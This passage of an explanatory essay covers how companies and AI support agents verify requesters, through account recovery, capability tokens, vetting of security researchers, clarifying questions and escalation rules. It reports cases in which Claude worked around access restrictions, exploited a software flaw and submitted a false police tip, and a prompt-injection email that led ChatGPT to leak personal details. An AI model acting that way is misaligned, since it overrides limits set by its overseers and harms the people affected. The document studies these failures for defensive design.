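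Codes that a service sends have at least six digits, and NIST normally allows no more than 100 failed attempts in a row. An attacker therefore has at most a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a code. With the same limit, an attacker would have a one in 100 chance of guessing a four-digit answer like the one De Ceukelaire guessed by telephone.

After every recovery, the service must notify the account holder at the addresses on file. The notice comes too late to stop an intruder's first login, but it lets the real owner object before the intruder has had weeks of access. NIST also accepts waiting periods during recovery, which give the owner more time to respond but will annoy impatient customers.

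However, NIST also lets a service offer another recovery method, such as a conversation with its staff, if it analyses the risk and documents the method. A service could reject security questions on its website but still let a sympathetic employee reset the same account by phone. An AI support agent could be allowed to make the same kind of exception.

Official advice to help desks in 2025 was less specific than NIST's rules. After attacks on several British retailers, Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, told organisations to review how their help desks authenticate staff during password resets. New Zealand's NCSC knew of attackers who had used similar methods against a number of organisations there. In *Attack on the helpdesk*, it recommended clear criteria for what workers need before they reveal sensitive information or reset a password. It also said help-desk staff need support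 "to remain wary". Clear criteria will probably help for longer, since the effect of warning staff seems to fade quickly.

Criminals also impersonate IT staff to break into companies, and the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks* reports a British warning about them. Anderson adds that fraudsters who persuade bank customers to transfer money typically confuse them about the bank's security procedures, which most customers already find mysterious. A company can make impersonation harder by telling customers in advance what its staff will never ask for, and by giving employees a number to call before they follow instructions from someone in IT.

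### Keeping the check outside the conversation

A check cannot protect an account if the assistant is free to skip it. The agents in the SEA benchmark skipped most of the checks available to them, despite their instructions. An operator gets much more protection from software that blocks the requested action until the requester passes the check.

In such a system, the agent can start a check but cannot record that anyone has passed it. A separate program contacts the account holder and, if the answer is satisfactory, issues a short-lived approval for one action on one account. The tool that resets passwords rejects every request that lacks this approval. The conversation is not an input to that tool, so a requester who has convinced the agent still cannot get a reset without the approval. The agent can therefore be as friendly as its operator likes and take the time to help a confused customer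 find the message with the code.

The same arrangement works for people. A help-desk worker who cannot reset a password without the approval does not have to refuse anyone, and can truthfully say that the system prevents the reset. Attackers can bribe staff as well as deceive them, and the arrangement also stops a dishonest worker from acting alone. NIST requires organisations to guard against collusion by employees who take part in identity checks.

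The software can be faulty, as Meta's explanation of the Instagram takeovers illustrates. Companies therefore need to send it requests that it should reject and see whether it does. NIST recommends independent tests of fraud controls. Anderson says that sending fake attacks to employees distresses them without changing their behaviour much, a drawback that testing the software avoids.

### The confused deputy

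An assistant can misuse its access without believing a false story. The programmer Norm Hardy named this problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, using an example from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could choose the file where it saved debugging information. The compiler also saved usage statistics in a system folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there.

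Tymshare kept its billing records in a folder where its compiler had permission to write. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging information. The operating system allowed this, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler had worked as its programmers intended, but it had one permission from Tymshare and another from the customer, and no way to specify which one it was using.

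Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a token for the customer's own output file, and Tymshare would give it a separate token for the statistics. A customer without permission to change the billing file would have no token for it, so knowing its name would not be enough to change it. Hardy rejected having the compiler refuse certain file names, because some people had good reason to write in the folder that held the billing file, and the list of sensitive files would keep changing.

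An AI support agent with access to every account is in the same position as Hardy's compiler whenever a requester names someone else's account. Its operator can apply Hardy's solution by requiring customers to sign in and giving the agent a token that works only for that customer's account. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents and predicts that a web full of agents will produce confused deputies "at superhuman rates". This is a forecast from a company that sells security tools, but flaws like those Beede found in Slack assistants closely fit Hardy's description.

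Capabilities do not fully solve the problem for AI agents. Hardy's compiler would have had fixed code specifying which token to use for which file, but a language model chooses the token itself, and a requester can influence that choice. An agent that holds tokens for two customers at once might use the wrong one, so it is safer to give it only one at a time. Capabilities also don't help a customer who is locked out, because they cannot sign in to give the agent a token. Account recovery has to establish who the person is before anyone can issue one.

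### Agents that act for someone else

When an AI agent contacts a company on a customer's behalf, the company needs to know which agent it is, whom it represents and what that person has allowed. Many online services use access tokens, which let one program act for a person on another service. NIST warns services not to treat such a token as a sign that the person is present, since it may remain valid long after they have left. A shop that receives an order with a valid token knows that the customer once gave the agent access, but not that the customer wants this purchase today. If an action is expensive or irreversible, the shop can ask the customer to confirm it through a separate channel.

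Criminals also impersonate AI agents. *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* (Fadilpašić, November 2026) reported that they were doing this to get into companies' systems, and advised readers to be careful which agents they approve. An employee who approves an agent, much like a help-desk worker who enrols a new phone, may be giving an attacker lasting access.

### Vetting security professionals

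When someone asks an AI model for help exploiting a software flaw, there is no account to check. AI developers have responded by checking who security professionals are before offering them fuller help. In OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), the company wrote that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". By late 2026, both it and Anthropic offered several levels:

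| Level | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks and developing tools for them |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work |
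| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and developing exploits |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks individuals for a government photo ID, a description of their work and sometimes a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team access needs further evidence, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers sources it can check itself, like a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level. OpenAI requires individuals to be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key, and limits everyone to systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

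Identity is only indirect evidence of purpose, but checking it can still help. Attackers may be unwilling to show a passport, and a developer can trace and exclude those who do. Suppose 990 honest people and 10 attackers want help with security work. If 80% of the honest people and only one attacker get approval, attackers make up about 0.1% of the approved group, down from 1%. But the unapproved group now has 198 honest people and 9 attackers, so the share of attackers in it has risen to more than 4%. This gives the developer more reason to refuse that group, although about 96% of the people in it are honest.

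Those honest people are likely to include students, hobbyists and others who work alone. Neither company lets individuals apply for the levels that cover test attacks. Anthropic's route for small testing firms without a recognised credential requires at least two testers with offensive security certifications, so a one-person firm can't use it. OpenAI relaxes the restrictions on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, only for Daybreak Red users, so individuals get the standard restrictions. Anthropic's programme also excludes free accounts and normally requires members to let the company retain their data.

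Mistakes in vetting can be hard to correct. An earlier OpenAI help page allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. OpenAI also apologised for a technical error that had led it to withdraw some individuals' access, and invited people to reapply without promising to restore it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and aims to decide on Defense applications within two days. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described a researcher whom Claude refused in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. It suggested that early approvals favoured people with public work and ties to a known organisation, which would put newcomers at a disadvantage.

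Approved accounts are also worth stealing because whoever controls one inherits its owner's approval, so both companies attach security conditions. OpenAI requires individual users to have the physical key, and from December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived access keys, even at the Defense level. Attackers have already used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

Vetting reveals little about why someone is making a request. A qualified professional can still attack a former employer. Anthropic prohibits requests with "stated malicious intent", but attackers can leave their intent unstated. OpenAI says in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. It also warns that its safeguards may still block an approved user whose request is too ambiguous.

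Anthropic also relies largely on the applicant's word that they have permission to attack a particular system. It asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but its published rules include no step in which Anthropic contacts the owner. Asking the owner would let Anthropic check whether a test is authorized instead of having to judge the applicant's purpose. It would have exposed the false story in the 2025 espionage campaign, because any of the targets could have said that it had not ordered a test. But this would be slow and would not work for research on widely used software, which has no single owner who can speak for everyone at risk.

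## Clarifying questions, escalation and limits on authority

A clarifying question works well when the confusion is honest. A customer who asks a company to "cancel everything" may mean one order, a subscription or the whole account, and a single question settles which. But a dishonest requester will give whichever answer gets the help, and the assistant often cannot reach the account's owner to ask them instead.

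A clarifying question protects the account holder only if the assistant can check the answer, or if the answer limits what the requester receives. Suppose a salesperson asks for the full customer list, and the clerk asks which customers the salesperson is about to visit. The salesperson names three. The clerk can check this against the sales calendar, or can send only those three records without checking. If the salesperson is lying, they get three records instead of the whole list, and the company has a written claim that it can later compare with what they did. Asking "What do you need it for?" and then sending everything would protect the company much less.

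### Questions that coach the requester

Some clarifying questions give an impostor useful information. Suppose two customers are named Anna Berg, and the worker asks a caller whether she is the one in Leeds or the one in York. An impostor who had only a name now knows where both customers live, and whichever city she picks is right for one of the accounts. If the worker instead asks which city is on the account, most honest callers can answer just as easily, and the impostor learns almost nothing. Questions about purpose can also give away an answer. Asking "Is this for the audit?" supplies an acceptable reason that the requester may not have thought of.

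An AI agent could easily reveal account details in a clarifying question, because offering a few options is good service in most conversations. Its operator can prevent this by limiting what the agent sees. Until the requester has passed a check, the agent should have only what the requester has said and what the company tells everyone. With that information, it can ask whether someone wants to change a password or close an account, but it cannot offer a choice of the email addresses on file.

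An agent can also coach the requester while refusing, by explaining what seemed suspicious. A company can avoid this by publishing one list of accepted proofs for everybody. Honest customers can then prepare, and impostors gain little as long as the proofs are hard to fake.

### How often AI agents ask

Several 2026 studies measured whether AI agents ask clarifying questions when their instructions are unclear. None involved dishonest requesters, so they show whether agents notice missing information, but not whether asking would stop a fraud.

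Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 kinds of routine maintenance work, such as deleting old files or undoing a software release. Each instruction had 32 versions, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could act without anyone's approval. They asked a question in between 1.7% and 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and its harness (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions). When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases.

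Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, presumably because "which of these four folders?" is an easy question to ask. The possible damage made almost no difference to how often they acted, which was in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% of runs where it would spread through a shared system. A careful employee would hesitate much more in the second situation. The models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may be more cautious, but an operator should not assume that an agent will recognise high stakes by itself.

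The harness also affected how often a model asked clarifying questions. One model asked in 31.8% of runs in its developer's own harness and 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that the developer's harness made asking easier by offering a tool for it.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared unclear goals, context and constraints in 48 tasks. Across 20,160 runs with five models and four harnesses, agents rarely asked clarifying questions. When something was unclear, they asked at an average rate of between 8.5% and 10.7% in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. Removing a constraint, such as a ban on opening certain files, hardly changed how often agents finished the task (77.5% compared with 77.0%), but the share of runs in which they respected the constraint fell from 98.7% to 4.7%.

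Nobody had told the agents about the restriction, so they were not disobeying it. A support agent is in the same position if its operator forgets to forbid something, because it has no sign that a rule is missing and so no reason to ask. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to every question the agents did ask would have raised compliance only to 9.4%.

Agents can also ask too much, which wastes the time of whoever has to answer. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured both errors. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a simulated colleague who answered only questions about those facts. An agent could not solve a task without all of them. The results for the database tasks, with three attempts at each, were:

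| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could look at the database, but 11% when it could only read the task. A support agent that asks all its questions at the start might likewise miss an ambiguity that appears later, such as two accounts in the same name.

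Training helps agents ask for clarification. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for finding the gaps with relevant questions, and it then solved more tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that a trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including clear ones. But the simulated colleague in *HiL-Bench* was honest and knew the answer. An agent that learns from such colleagues to rely on every reply might be easier for an impostor to fool. Developers could test this by having a dishonest simulated colleague give some of the answers.

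### What an escalation rule needs

If the requester's answers don't settle the matter, the assistant can escalate it. A usable rule specifies what triggers escalation, who receives the case, what evidence goes with it, and what happens to the request in the meantime.

For example, a bank could require its agent to escalate any request to change payment details made within a week of a password reset. The agent would send the fraud officer on duty the requester's own words and the account's recent history. The old details would stay in force until the officer decides.

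A rule to escalate "anything suspicious" is much weaker, because it leaves the decision to the assistant the requester is trying to convince. Sending cases to a shared inbox lets everyone assume someone else is reading them. An officer who receives only the agent's summary may be reading the impostor's story in more professional language. If the new details take effect while the officer is busy, a slow answer has the same result as approval.

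Anthropic uses a similar rule when it tests its own models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape a testing environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks any flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The model under test does not control whether this happens. A help desk could also take the decision away from its agent, but it should not end every flagged conversation so abruptly, since many of the customers would be honest.

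### Why people stay silent or approve by habit

Escalation often fails because employees don't want to bother a superior. A new help-desk worker may worry that the supervisor will find the question stupid, or that a real executive will resent the delay. An impostor posing as an executive benefits from both worries. Overload also discourages escalation. If the supervisor takes 40 minutes to reply while other callers wait, the worker soon learns to decide alone.

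Supervisors who do receive the cases may approve them by habit, a problem that also arises when people approve an AI agent's actions. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic introduced a mode with fewer prompts to address what it called approval fatigue. Most of the approved actions may have been fine, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. But someone who ends up approving almost every prompt has little reason to read the next one closely.

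Suppose an agent asks a manager to approve 100 payments a day, and one in 1,000 is fraudulent. Spending 30 seconds on each takes 50 minutes a day, and the manager sees a fraud about once in ten days. If the agent asks only about the five largest payments, the manager can spend ten minutes on each in the same time. If all the frauds are among those five, one request in 50 is fraudulent, which gives the manager more reason to check each one carefully. Attackers who learn that only the largest payments are reviewed will keep theirs smaller, so smaller payments need their own limits.

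Training can discourage a model from asking questions, much as fear of embarrassment in front of a supervisor can discourage an employee. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding models for completing tasks favours acting over asking. Trinh and colleagues similarly criticise most benchmarks for scoring a lucky guess as highly as a clarifying question.

An agent's permission prompt may also look the same whether the action is routine or doubtful. By contrast, when a human clerk asks whether a payment looks odd, the supervisor knows that the clerk has doubts. A company could send routine approvals to one queue and the agent's doubts to another, with a sentence on what seems wrong.

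### Agents that leave safety to each other

A company might divide customer service among several agents, with one identifying customers and another changing their accounts. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied how such a division affects safety when nobody is attacking. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

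Either a single agent or a team of one project manager and eight programmers did the work, with all team members running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a company cannot predict from a model's general ability how safely a team of its copies will behave.

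Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe. When they saw a harmful result, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job.

Requiring the programmers to escalate safety concerns to the project manager did not close the gap on the sepsis task. One likely reason is that an agent cannot escalate a problem it has not looked for. The manager was also poorly equipped to fix problems, with tools to read the team's files but not to edit them. Making one programmer the safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better, though results varied by model. The most reliable remedy was to appoint a safety lead and also give the whole team written safety requirements.

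The agent that identifies customers and the agent that resets passwords could each assume that the other had done the checking. A company could reduce this risk by making one of them responsible for the whole process. But the experiment did not test its safety lead against people who lied. Attackers would most want to convince an agent that could waive checks, so a company should let the responsible agent stop an action but not make exceptions.

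### Agents that work around restrictions

A restriction is a natural point for an agent to stop and ask. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude carried on, mostly by working around the restriction. Claude reached data that was available only with an access token or for a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The report gives examples but does not measure how often Claude stops when it should.

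Claude also submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty. Requiring a person to approve every form before it went to a real organisation would have given someone the chance to stop this one.

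Nobody needed to deceive Claude in these cases. An agent that gets around restrictions to finish an honest task may do the same for an impostor, who only has to give it a task that seems worth finishing. Prokerala reports that Anthropic responded by restricting some of its models' internet access during testing, a safeguard that does not depend on the models' judgement.

### An agent that its employer expects to be deceived

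Security planning can also assume that some lies will work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. The employer gives the worker rules but expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so fixed systems limit how much the worker can refund to a customer and flag emails that may be fraudulent. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls that a human should have in a similar situation.

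OpenAI illustrates the problem with an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like an ordinary message about a work project, but was written to make ChatGPT send an employee's personal details to an outsider. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. This figure covers one email and one user request, so it is not a general success rate. OpenAI says filters that look for malicious text usually miss such well-developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie.

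OpenAI says most attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but it gives no figures. For the rest, a separate system detects when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The system either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and has ChatGPT try another way. Asking the user makes sense here because the attacker is someone else, whereas a stranger who asks a company's agent for access to an account may be the attacker.

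The controls that suit a human worker may be too loose for an AI agent doing the same job. Suppose a company caps each refund at $50. A worker who takes 40 calls a day can lose at most $2,000 a day to fraud, but an agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day could lose $500,000. The company also needs to limit total refunds and notice when many go to the same bank account or address.

An attacker can use up a limit on the total, leaving nothing for honest customers that day. Once the limit is reached, it would be better to have people review further refunds or to pay them a few days later. Limits are also less useful for things that have no amount, such as access to medical records. A company can limit how many records an agent opens in an hour, but the attacker may want only one.

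Confirmation fails when the account holder has also been deceived. Suppose a fraudster convinces a man that his savings are in danger and that he must move them to a new account. He tells his AI agent to make the transfer and confirms when the agent asks. He would pass a check of his identity and authority because he owns the money. A bank clerk might notice that he was frightened or that someone was instructing him by phone, but an agent that receives a typed request might see no sign of either.

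A better confirmation would warn that fraudsters often tell people to move money to a "safe" account. The man may still proceed, especially if the fraudster has told him to expect the warning. A delay gives him time to talk to someone else, and the bank could also notify a relative he has named in advance.

OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human worker, but adds that using one is not always feasible or cost-effective. Companies that choose a cheaper model for customer service therefore have more reason to limit what it can do.

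### What honest requesters pay

Some of these protections are hardest on the people who most need help. A customer with memory problems may recognise their old address but not recall it, so they can't answer an open question that gives nothing away to an impostor. Escalation makes people wait and perhaps explain everything again, which is tiring for someone who speaks the language badly. A refund cap delays refunds for customers with the largest losses. Someone who cannot see the screen or copy a code before it expires may be unable to confirm a payment by phone.

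An average failure rate can hide which honest callers are turned away most often. Suppose 100,000 honest people call a help desk, and 10% of them are confused, disabled or not fluent. If 32% of this group fail the check and 2% of everyone else, the overall failure rate is 5%, which may look acceptable. But 3,200 of the 5,000 people turned away come from a tenth of the callers. A company will discover this only if it tests its procedure with such customers. The honest requests in the SEA benchmark were calm and clear, so it would not reveal the problem either.

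A worker or agent can often offer partial help that would be of little use to an impostor, such as explaining the procedure, freezing a bank card, sending a document to the address on file or booking an appointment at a branch. A customer who has just lost a wallet then gets the most urgent help immediately, without having to prove anything. A hostile former partner could request a card freeze out of spite, so the account holder needs a quick way to reverse it.

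For everything else, the company can offer a slower route, such as an in-person visit or a waiting period during which it notifies the account holder. This route should require evidence as strong as the faster one does, or attackers will choose it. The company should also open it to anyone who asks. If workers offer an easier route only to people who sound confused, they reward feigned confusion and fail to help customers who hide their difficulties out of embarrassment.

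Some customers need someone else to speak for them. A company that refuses to deal with helpers shuts these customers out, but if it accepts anyone who claims to be a carer, impostors can make the same claim. Customers can register a helper in advance, but this doesn't help someone who has a stroke before registering one. Their family may need a slower procedure that uses legal or medical documents.

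AI agents could make the checks easier. An agent can explain a step in the customer's language, repeat it as often as needed, and wait while they look for their glasses.

A slower route does little for someone who needs money for food today. The bank could advance a small sum at its own risk, say $50, and hold the rest until the customer passes the check. An impostor could then get $50 per account, so the bank would also have to limit the number of advances and watch for several going to the same person.
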